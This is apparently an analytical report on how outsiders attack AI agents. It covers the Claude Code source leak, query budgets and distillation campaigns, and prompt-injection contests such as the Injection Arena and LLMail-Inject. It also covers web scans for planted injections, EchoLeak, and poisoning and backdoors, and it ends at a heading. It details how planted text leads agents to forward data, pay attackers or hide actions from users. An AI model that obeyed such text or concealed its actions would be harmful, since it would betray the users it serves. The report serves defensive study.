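On March 31, 2026, Anthropic published a Claude Code update that accidentally included a debugging file from which anyone could recover the program's readable source code. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* puts the leak at about 512,000 lines. The code showed how the program assembles its system prompt, defines its tools, grants permissions and enforces its sandbox. Anthropic withdrew the update and sent takedown notices, but copies had spread within hours. *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, an October 2026 benchmark, cites an unofficial copy.

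The leak of Claude Code's source code exposed the harness and some of its defenses, but no model weights. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, so attackers could already install it and test attacks on it. With the source code, they could also see why an attack had failed.

Criminals used the leak as bait within 48 hours. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, they offered "leaked" copies of Claude Code that installed password-stealing malware. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) reports that one of these pages ranked near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code". Trend Micro believes the same group had run similar schemes since February, using the names of more than 25 software brands. The criminals did not need to know anything about the weights, the harness or its defenses.

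A flaw reported days later did involve such knowledge, though in a researcher's demonstration rather than a criminal attack. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* describes a weakness in the deny rules, which are meant to block risky commands. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* explains that a long enough chain of commands made the agent ask the user for permission when it should have refused. Adversa had to know how one defense worked to find the flaw from the code, but it didn't need the model's weights. The company, which sells AI security services, criticized the product for violating Kerckhoffs's principle.

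Adversa might have found the flaw without the leak, because other researchers had already found serious problems in Claude Code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes two vulnerabilities that Check Point Research disclosed in February 2026, which Anthropic has since patched. One let a malicious code project run commands before the user had agreed to trust it, and the other sent the user's login tokens to an attacker. Both depended on how the harness handled a project's settings.

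Researchers can also learn how the harness works by combining several sources. SpecterOps' *An Evening with Claude (Code)* (2025) describes a researcher who started from an account of a debugging file exposed in one of Claude Code's first releases. The program had changed a great deal since then, so the researcher compared published reports of earlier flaws with how the current version responded.

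Trend Micro expects the leak to have longer-lasting effects because attackers who know the exact wording and order of the agent's safety instructions could tailor prompt injections to them. However, it gives no example of such an injection, and it is promoting a product for governing agents. A leaked system prompt would be more useful against an agent built on an open-weight model, because the attacker could compute gradients with the agent's real instructions in place instead of guessing them.

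## Attackers who can only send queries

An attacker without the weights or source code can still send inputs to a system and study the outputs. What they can achieve depends on what each query returns and how many queries they can send before cost or detection stops them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), an early treatment of these limits, covers attackers with few queries, attackers who see only part of a classifier's output and attackers who see only its final answer. It also demonstrates an attack on Google's commercial image-recognition service.

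### What comes back

Suppose a phishing detector returns a score between 0 and 1. An attacker slightly alters a fake login page, sees the score fall from 0.83 to 0.79, and keeps the change. If the detector returned only a label, both versions would be labeled "phishing", and the attacker couldn't tell whether a change helped until one pushed the page across the threshold.

When an image classifier returns only labels, the best attack that Suya and colleagues cite succeeds 20 percent of the time with 10,000 queries. Attacks almost always succeed within the same number of queries if the classifier returns a full set of scores. Many commercial services return scores for just the few most likely labels, but Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for that case. They adapted a stronger attack to use the top score alone, but an attack that ignored the score still mostly beat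 it. They take this as a sign that researchers have neglected the setting, since the extra information should help.

Language models usually return text, without a numerical score that an attacker could optimize. But a reply can show that the model partly complied, or why it refused. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) assumes an attacker who sees only text and shows that the replies can still guide a step-by-step search. Hiding a model's output probabilities therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

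An employee who attacks the office assistant gets this kind of feedback, but a stranger who emails it may learn only whether the contracts arrived.

### How many queries an attack takes

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the text-search method that uses a model's gradients to shortlist replacements, gives a sense of how large a budget can get. In a standard setup it looks for a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). It runs for 500 steps and tries 512 candidate strings at each step:

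500 × 512 = 256,000

An attacker who runs the search on their own computer can test each candidate input privately. Against a hosted model, each test would be a query. The same search would probably take even more queries for a query-only attacker, who has no gradient to shortlist the candidates.

The top contestants in the 2021 anti-phishing contest needed far fewer queries. The winners used 320, one eight-hundredth of 256,000, and the third-placed contestant used 608, about one four-hundredth. But their task was different, since they had to disguise web pages rather than find a string of text. They also got generous feedback, because the detectors returned a phishing probability for every page.

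The contest rewarded using few queries, so the winner's 320 shows how few people can use when they try to limit them. Apruzzese and colleagues report that four teams achieved a perfect score. The runner-up used 343 queries and the fourth-placed team used 9,982, probably by automating the work. A criminal who isn't ranked on query count might well prefer the fourth team's approach, because it seems to have needed little human effort.

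Recent automated jailbreaks need even fewer queries. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) compares several methods that average between about 8 and 50 queries per successful jailbreak, including some sent to the attacker's own helper model. A limit of under 100 queries, which some practitioners reported to Grosse and colleagues, would have stopped all four top teams in the contest but would still allow these methods. The counts come from attacks on models the attacker could query directly, so they don't measure how many emails a stranger would need to send an agent.

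*Fair ASR* (2026) compares jailbreaks under equal budgets and proposes measuring those budgets mainly in calls to the target model. Every black-box attack needs these calls, and providers restrict them through quotas and rate limits. Repeated hostile queries can also lead to warnings or a suspended account. The paper argues that assuming unlimited calls misrepresents what real attackers can do.

Facebook's spam defenses show how a platform can enforce a query budget without announcing it. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first layer automatically blocks attacks that query the system repeatedly in a short time. An account that looks only slightly suspicious may get a lower rate limit. The same input can also get different responses at different times, so an attacker can't be sure whether their edit changed the result.

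### Errors in published query attacks

Papers on query-only attacks against image classifiers have reported success rates above 95 percent with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2025) argues that such attacks work less well against online services than in experiments, because researchers usually run them on their own machines and give the attacker information that a real service would hide.

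A customer of an online service uploads a compressed image, and the service shrinks it to the size its model expects. Compression can erase some of the attacker's tiny changes. Many experiments mistakenly skip these steps and alter the image after it has been shrunk. This assumes that the attacker knows the right size, and it leaves far fewer pixels to search. Some experiments also send pixel values that a real service would reject.

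Wu and colleagues built an image-recognition service that accepts uploads the way commercial services do, then tried three well-known attacks on 1,000 images, with up to 1,000 queries per image. Two of the attacks did much worse through the service than on a local model. The third succeeded only about 5 percent of the time in either setting. Wu and colleagues say they test cloud services, but the only one they describe attacking is their own, so the size of the drop on a commercial product is uncertain.

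The team reported that commercial services charged about $1 per 1,000 requests and took 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer each one. The full experiment would have cost $1,000 at that rate, which helps explain why researchers work locally, but that is only $1 per image. An attacker who needed 256,000 queries would spend $256 and wait between one and a half and six days if they sent them one at a time. Language models charge by length of text, so the price for an agent would differ. The team also released software that sends queries in parallel, which shortens the wait. Neither money nor time looks like much of a barrier to a determined attacker, which leaves detection as the main obstacle.

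Suya and colleagues found that experiments can also understate how effective attacks are. One published attack needed an average of 1,242 queries, compared with 2,317 for an older attack, but it used four substitute models and the older attack used none. When the researchers added the same four models to the older attack, its average fell to 117 queries.

They found a similar problem in attacks that search using only substitute models, without querying the target. Researchers often stop these attacks after a fixed number of steps, 40 in one commonly copied setup. When they let one such attack run longer, its success rate rose from under 20 percent to nearly 80 percent. A real attacker has no reason to stop at step 40, and the target can't see the extra computation.

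### Campaigns to copy models

In 2026, AI companies published figures on distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. The figures made it easier to judge whether anyone would send hundreds of thousands of queries. Developers routinely distill their own models, but their terms of service forbid outsiders from doing so without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, or roughly 700 per account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a smaller campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at making Google's Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google's systems recognized the campaign in real time. The last column of the table compares each campaign with the 256,000-query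 search.

| Campaign | Reported volume | Number of 256,000-query searches |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed actors, against Gemini | over 100,000 prompts | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek, against Claude | over 150,000 exchanges | 0.6 |
| Moonshot AI, against Claude | over 3.4 million exchanges | 13 |
| MiniMax, against Claude | over 13 million exchanges | 51 |

Later accusations were broader. A joint US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on Chinese distillation campaigns names six companies and puts the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since late 2024. Anthropic raised its own count of companies to seven the same month, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

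OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models until the reasoning came out, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. This was a query-only attack on something the provider had deliberately withheld. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI said in November it was banning linked accounts by the thousands, and in some weeks by the tens of thousands.

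The companies have an interest in these numbers. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, and outsiders can't check how it traced the accounts. Which customers count as attackers is also debatable. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* quotes Erik Cambria, a professor of AI in Singapore, who says that "the boundary between legitimate use and adversarial exploitation is often blurry". A provider that mistook ordinary heavy users for attackers would overstate the total. But a provider can count exchanges from its logs, and even if Anthropic had overcounted tenfold, more than a million would remain.

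A budget of 256,000 queries is therefore realistic for a well-funded attacker. It may be realistic for others too, because the companies bought much of their access from commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with other customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Spread over that network, 256,000 queries would be about 13 per account. The US agencies say that some operations also switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

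However, copying a model is easier to hide than searching for an attack. Each exchange in a copying campaign is useful by itself, and many of the prompts look harmless until someone sees thousands like them. An attacker searching for a string that breaks a model's rules sends many variants of the same suspicious request, and each step depends on earlier results, so the accounts have to coordinate. The companies' figures include no case of anyone using such a network to search for an attack on an agent.

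Providers can also reduce the number of queries an attacker can send. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. If the same cut applied to queries, a campaign of 13 million would shrink to between 130,000 and 1.3 million. A 256,000-query search would fit within the higher figure but not the lower one.

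A provider can instead make each query less likely to succeed. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If each try were independent, an attacker would need an average of about two tries against the older model and 500 against the newer one. An attacker with thousands of accounts could easily make 500 tries, although real attempts may differ from those in OpenAI's tests.

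### Rehearsing on a rented copy

Attackers can send all these queries because the model's owner sells access to it. With agents, however, an outsider usually can't query the victim's own assistant. Only employees can type requests to the office assistant, and a stranger who emailed it hundreds of trial messages would probably attract attention. But if the company bought its assistant from a vendor, the stranger can often buy a subscription to the same product, fill an account with invented mail and practice there.

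An attacker who rehearses on their own account with the vendor may be able to send thousands of queries there, but only one or two emails in the real attack. The vendor could notice the rehearsal and close the account, but the victim would see only the finished message. A company that raises an alarm only after repeated failed attempts would miss this attacker.

Rehearsal also gives much better feedback, because the attacker plays both the stranger and the employee. They can plant a message, ask for a summary and read the reply. If the product displays its tool calls, they can see those too, and the feedback may be close to the transcripts that Damianakis and Psounis gave their simulated attacker.

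Some evidence suggests that attackers rehearse against other security systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes slightly varied samples from one malware family that a single account uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, possibly to learn which versions got caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions persistent attackers who "continuously test our safeguards". Neither source describes someone practicing on a rented agent before attacking a particular company.

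Rehearsing an attack can also be slow. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that to learn whether the commercial detector they studied had flagged a phishing page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's security product, load the page and wait to see whether it ended up on a blocklist. Rehearsing against an agent that answers within seconds is much more convenient.

An attacker who rents a copy of the office assistant can test whether the model tends to follow a planted passage and see which actions the standard setup blocks or asks the user to approve. They can also run the same message fifty times to measure how reliably it works.

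The attacker's copy of the assistant lacks the victim's data and memory. An attacker who sends a message asking for contracts gets nothing if the company keeps them in a system the assistant can't open, and has to guess the names of files and colleagues. An assistant that has worked for someone for months may also have stored notes that change how it treats outside mail, while the copy's memory starts empty unless the attacker invents a history for it.

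The victim's settings may matter most. An administrator may have turned off outside mail, added a filter or required approval for attachments. Suppose a message works in 60 percent of rehearsals, but only half of the vendor's customers let the assistant send mail outside the company without approval. The expected success rate across customers is then 30 percent. The attacker can't learn from rehearsals whether a particular company allows it.

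The attacker also doesn't know what the employee will ask for that day, but this didn't hinder the attacks in Hofer and colleagues' experiments.

If the company built its assistant itself, the attacker can't rent an identical product but can often rent the underlying model from its provider. They would then have to guess the system prompt, the tools and the filters, which would make their rehearsal a less reliable guide to how the real assistant will behave.

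## Attackers who plant text for the agent to read

An attacker who has tested a message on a rented copy still has to get the victim's agent to read it. Outsiders usually can't type requests to the agent, so they leave text where it will read it. This is data-only access at run time, meaning the attacker can alter some of what a deployed agent reads and nothing else. Emails, calendar invitations, product reviews, web pages and comments in a code repository can all carry such text. So can an error report, if a coding agent reads it and an outsider can influence what the failing program writes there.

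An attacker who plants text for an agent to read doesn't need the model's weights, an account with the victim or a stolen password. But they have little control over what happens once the text is in place.

### The steps of a planted-text attack

For a stranger's email to make the office assistant forward the contracts, four things have to happen in order:

1. The agent retrieves the text. If the employee asks about the budget and the assistant searches for relevant mail, a message about parking never reaches the model.
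2. The text gets past any filter that looks for injections.
3. The model follows the text instead of treating it as something to summarize.
4. The model calls the right tool with the right details. If it sends the contracts to a misspelled address, the attacker gets nothing.

Some attacks also fail if the user notices them. An employee who sees that the assistant has scheduled a strange payment may be able to cancel it, but noticing a leaked contract doesn't undo the leak.

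The chance that the whole attack works is the product of the chances at each step:

*P* = *r* × *f* × *m* × *d*

Here *r* is the chance of retrieval, *f* the chance of passing the filters, *m* the chance that the model follows the planted text, and *d* the chance that the details are right, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. If all four were 50 percent, the attack would work about 6 percent of the time. When a benchmark assumes that a step succeeds, it sets that step's chance to 1, which in this example doubles the measured success rate for each such step.

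Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, conclude that earlier benchmarks skip most of these steps. InjecAgent, for example, assumes in every test that the agent retrieves the planted text. They ran a public contest, also called LLMail-Inject, to test more of the steps, though it didn't cover all of them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on another contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which also left some steps untested.

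| Step | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieves the text | Granted | Granted in two of four levels, tested in the other two |
| The text gets past filters | No separate filter | Tested |
| The model follows the text | Tested | Tested |
| The tool call has the right details | Tested, but the attacker knew the exact call in advance | Tested, and the attacker did not know the tool's exact name |
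| The reply gives nothing away | Tested in 34 of 41 scenarios | Not tested |

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The security company Gray Swan AI ran the Arena for three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes, in collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, so some of them were assessing their own employers' models. However, participants saw each model only under a random name.

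Each of the 41 scenarios opens with a recorded conversation in which a user has asked an agent for something harmless. The conversation ends with a piece of outside content that has a gap for the participant to fill. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the gap is in a marketing email. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Eighteen scenarios involve agents that call tools, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer through its screen.

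In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then graded the agent's reply, mainly on whether it concealed the attack. Participants could try as often as they liked, read the results, and submit only the attempts they thought had worked. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 percent of all attempts.

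Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with that low rate for Claude Opus 4.5, participants beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the final results, across about 12,000 attempts. For most models, successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts.

These rates leave out attacks that caused the harmful action but left traces in the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its reply also passed the second check in roughly half of those cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reply passed in only about a quarter of the cases where it took the harmful action. If the harm is a leaked contract, the higher, overall rate of harmful actions matters more.

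In other ways, the contest favored the attacker. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text, including which tools the agent had used, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues call this more permissive than typical real-world conditions, where an attacker would have to learn these things through separate reconnaissance. They therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted text, not as a measure of how often real attacks occur.

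The upper bound is reasonable for an attacker's knowledge, but it could mislead someone estimating the danger of one finished message. The 0.5 percent average includes every failed draft, while an attacker who has rehearsed sends only a draft that worked. When the organizers reran a sample of successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A tested message sent under matching conditions is therefore far more likely to succeed than the average attempt.

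Attackers also don't necessarily have to know which model the victim uses or tailor the injection to its target. The organizers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the contest. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical texts that succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

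### LLMail-Inject

LLMail-Inject simulated an email assistant much like the office assistant. A participant wrote one email, a simulated user made a fixed request, and a language model with a tool for sending messages answered the request using the retrieved mail. To succeed, the participant had to make the model send a particular text to a particular address without any defense flagging the email.

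The contest had four levels:

- In level 1, the user asked for a summary of the two most recent emails, one of which was the attacker's.
- In level 2, the user asked for a summary of ten emails, with the attacker's in the middle.
- In level 3, the user asked about a named project and a search picked the ten most relevant emails, so the attacker's email had to rank among them.
- Level 4 worked like level 3, but the attacker also had to make the model find a profit forecast in another email and send it out.

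The organizers combined these levels with two models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and five defense setups, for a total of 40 combinations. The first setup marked outside text so that the model could tell it from the user's request. The second used a commercial text classifier, the third used a language model as a judge, and the fourth, TaskTracker, examined the model's internal activity for signs that it had drifted from its task. The fifth combined all four.

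Participants knew how the defenses worked but not the system prompt or the tool's exact name, and they couldn't read the model's replies. After each submission, however, they learned which steps had succeeded, and they faced no penalty for failing. A stranger who emails a real company gets much less feedback.

The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. The organizers then strengthened the defenses and ran a second phase in March and April 2025, which drew another 90,916. Altogether, 839 participants produced 208,095 distinct texts. The table shows the main-phase submissions at each step.

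| Step | Submissions remaining | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Participant submitted the email | 371,000 | |
| Assistant retrieved it | 362,000 | 98% |
| No defense flagged it | 180,000 | 50% |
| Model called the mail tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Address was correct | 6,100 | 85% |
| Content was also correct | 3,000 | 49% |

Less than 1 percent of submissions passed every stage. The 98 percent figure for retrieval is inflated because levels 1 and 2 always included the attacker's email. The last two rows show that more than half of the emails that escaped detection and got the model to use the mail tool still failed because the address or the content was wrong.

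The filters flagged 183,000 emails, of which 21,400 had triggered exactly the tool call the attack required. A benchmark without filters would have measured a success rate of about 6.6 percent instead of 0.8 percent, assuming participants had written the same emails.

The model called the mail tool for 19 percent of the flagged emails but only 4 percent of the unflagged ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between evading detection and getting the model to act. Combining the evasion rate from one experiment with the obedience rate from another would therefore overestimate how often attacks succeed.

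Teams that eventually succeeded first made an average of 89 failed submissions against the text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the language-model judge. The number varied widely, and some teams needed thousands. An outside attacker would probably have to make that many attempts on a rented copy of the system, and these would help only if the copy ran the same defense.

Combining defenses helped most. At level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, 60 percent of the teams that tried beat the text classifier, and 17 percent beat all the defenses combined. In the second phase, no team beat the combined defenses on that model. The organizers had changed several defenses at once, so they can't tell which change was responsible.

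### Results on newer models

The models in both contests date from 2025 or earlier. Gray Swan AI plans to repeat the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and models. In the meantime, replaying old attacks against newer systems gives partial evidence of how vulnerable they are.

The Arena's curated attacks worked 16 percent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which came out too late for the contest, and 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed LLMail-Inject attacks on models that had not been in their contest. The attacks worked 47 percent of the time on GPT-5 mini and 23 percent on GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting. On older agent benchmarks, GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2 percent of the time. The replays counted any unauthorized tool call as a success, so they didn't measure whether an email would also have passed a filter.

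Replays probably understate the danger from an attacker who writes for the newer model. The team had GPT-5.4 write 500 new texts based on techniques that had worked in the contest. Ninety succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini (18 percent) and ten against GPT-5.2 (2 percent). Nobody revised the texts that failed, so an attacker who did would presumably succeed more often.

Newer models thus seem harder to hijack, but the evidence doesn't support treating any of them as immune.

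### Injections on public web pages

The contests measured what people can do when invited to attack. Researchers have also searched the public web to find out what people plant without being asked.

*AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes Google's search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a monthly snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages. The team first looked for well-known injection phrases. Most matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection, so the team used Google's Gemini model to sort them and had people review the results.

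Most of what remained was mild. Some site owners had planted pranks, such as instructions to change the assistant's tone, and others wanted to shape summaries of their pages, promote their business or keep AI agents away. The team also found a few attempts to steal data and a few commands to delete a user's files. They judged these unsophisticated and saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

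The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google also compares archive snapshots spanning only a few months, which is a short period for inferring a trend.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected devices, bringing the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages.

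The researchers sorted the instances by apparent purpose. Some fit more than one category.

| Apparent purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Restrict the reuse of content or personal information | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 |
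| Extract secrets | 13 |

Site operators had planted about 81 percent of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Many of them seem to be defending their content against whoever runs the scraper, which is quite different from a stranger trying to steal a company's contracts. The texts also tend to stay up. Of the affected pages for which the researchers could find a copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection then.

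Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of these texts by asking 13 models to summarize the pages containing them, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6 percent). In six of those 81, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it. Small models given plain text followed injected instructions most often, in 8 percent of runs. Plain text removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden from human readers, so the injection looks like part of the page.

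Low compliance didn't always mean that a model had resisted. When the researchers supplied the raw response from the web server, only 0.2 percent of runs followed the instruction, but about a quarter of runs failed because the input was too long. The researchers tested only summaries and did not measure whether a changed summary would lead to a harmful action. An agent that goes on to use tools might behave better or worse.

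### Attempts to steal or deceive

Reports from security companies focus on the malicious minority. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the page. Unit 42 called it the first reported case of its kind but knew of no confirmed success against a working ad reviewer.

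The same report, from March 2026, lists twelve more cases. Unit 42 ranks their severity by what the attacker apparently wanted, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. A page telling an agent to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if no agent ever obeyed it. This weakens the company's claim that attackers are "actively" weaponizing prompt injection, since the pages show that people are trying but the report identifies no victim.

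In July 2026, Zscaler, another security company, described two campaigns that came closer to ordinary crime. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that one site posed as software documentation and contained hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 license key by sending cryptocurrency to the attacker. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the genuine site. In both campaigns, the attackers manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find the pages. Participants in the Arena did not have to do this, because the Arena assumed that agents would retrieve the attacker's text.

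Zscaler built an agent with web access and a way to make payments, and ran it with 26 models. Four of the models made the fraudulent payment. Two others accepted the fake DeBank site, but only when they had no trusted reference to compare it with. These results count models in one company's setup, so they don't measure how likely an agent in use is to pay.

Probably no real agent paid. SC Media reports that the attackers' wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. A Zscaler director suggested to SC Media that the attackers kept the price low to stay within agents' typical spending limits. If so, they were making assumptions about the harness without being able to see any particular victim's settings.

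OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. The monitor labels that summary as AI-generated, and the wallet evidence doesn't support the claim of losses. Counting the entry as realized harm would misclassify two attempted frauds as successful.

| Case | What the planted text asked for | Evidence of harm |
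|---|---|---|
| Scam advertisement (Unit 42) | Approval by an AI ad reviewer | No confirmed success |
| Four cases involving money (Unit 42) | A subscription, a donation, a shoe purchase or a $5,000 transfer | None reported |
| Two cases with destructive commands (Unit 42) | Deletion of a database or files | None reported |
| Six other cases (Unit 42) | Promotion, a favorable hiring decision, contact data or useless output | None reported |
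| Fake software documentation (Zscaler) | A payment of about $3 | None confirmed; no payment matched the price |
| Fake DeBank site (Zscaler) | Trust in the fake site | None reported |

Criminals may soon need less skill to attempt this. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint saw people on closed criminal forums developing injection tools and selling them by subscription. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also covered the development of such tools in August. Proofpoint takes this as a sign that attackers are preparing. An advertisement is evidence that a seller expects customers, but not that the tool works or that anyone has lost money to it. Proofpoint, Zscaler and Unit 42's owner all sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to draw attention to the threat.

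### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is much closer to the office assistant example than anything in the web scans. The attacker only had to send an email. According to the website Hive Security, the user didn't have to open the message or click on anything. When Copilot went through the mailbox for a routine summary, it sent files from the company's storage and chat services to a destination the attacker controlled.

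Microsoft gave the EchoLeak flaw an official vulnerability number, and Hive Security puts its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite EchoLeak as a reason for building their contest around email. The attack was only demonstrated, although Hive Security's account reads as if a theft had taken place.

The demonstration showed that one message from an outsider could carry out every step of an attack on a widely sold product, from retrieval to data loss. The attacker didn't need the model's weights or a stolen password, but did need to understand how Copilot handled mail and files, which someone could plausibly learn from their own subscription. A single working attack doesn't show how often it would succeed or how many drafts failed first.

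### Why web scans say little about targeted messages

The searches by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues used Common Crawl, which doesn't collect email, pages behind a login, or most social media. If criminals sent 10,000 emails with hidden instructions to carefully chosen companies, these searches would find none of them. They can also miss injections on the open web, because a site can show its injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and serve Common Crawl's crawler an innocent page.

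The wording of a targeted message would probably differ too. Both searches began with known injection phrases. A stranger writing to a particular company can avoid those phrases and make the message look like ordinary business. One winning email in LLMail-Inject read like a note from a colleague who wanted a forgotten message sent. A list of known phrases would likely miss more injections than the contest's commercial classifier, which was built to detect them. Two versions of that classifier caught only 60 to 68 percent of the first-phase emails that had made the model call the mail tool, and fewer than half of those from the second phase.

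People who plant text on public pages don't know which agents will read it, which tools those agents have, or whether the agents can reach anything valuable. This may be one reason so many of them ask only for nonsense. Someone who targets the office assistant can find out which product the company uses, practice on it, and ask for an action the product can perform. The 1.6 percent compliance rate for generic web text therefore isn't a sensible estimate for a message prepared this way.

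The scans are better evidence about agents that browse. An agent that an employee sends to read arbitrary websites is unlikely to encounter a skilled data thief's attack on any given page, if those pages resemble the ones in the archive. But the attackers Zscaler described manipulated search results to bring agents to their pages, and an agent that follows those results doesn't visit a random sample of the web.

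This evidence doesn't show that targeted injections are common. Prompt injections were rare among the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, and criminals may still find it easier to deceive employees directly. Google's team suggests that attackers weigh what an attack requires against what they would gain, and that injection used to look difficult and unreliable. Outsiders can't search private mailboxes, so only mail providers, agent vendors or the companies that receive the messages could produce a count for email comparable to those in the web studies.

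## Attackers who alter training data or stored memory

Poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from or with what an agent remembers between conversations. Its effects can appear weeks later, whereas instructions planted in an email can work only while the agent is reading the email. Poisoned training data can affect everyone who uses the model, but a poisoned memory affects only the people whose assistant draws on it.

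Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web. They then post-train it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Further training on a smaller dataset is also called fine-tuning. Attackers at any stage often want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. To exploit a backdoor in the office assistant, an attacker would have to get poisoned text into the training data and, perhaps a year later, get the trigger into the inbox.

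### A share of the data or a number of documents

Whether an outsider could do this to a large model depends on how the amount of poison must grow with the training data. If an attack needs a fixed share *s* of a dataset of *D* tokens, and each poisoned document has *L* tokens, the attacker has to place

*N* = *s* × *D* / *L*

documents. Under a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. With a share of 0.1 percent and documents of 1,680 tokens, the attacker needs about 7,100 documents for a model with 600 million parameters and about 155,000 for one with 13 billion. If the attack needs a fixed number of documents instead, a larger model is no harder to poison, and its larger dataset offers more places to hide them.

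Older research mostly assumed that attackers could alter a large share of the training data. Grosse and colleagues note that most academic attacks need access to more than 1 percent of it, and they consider the assumed shares impractical. For the model with 13 billion parameters, 1 percent would be about 1.5 million documents.

### Buying expired websites

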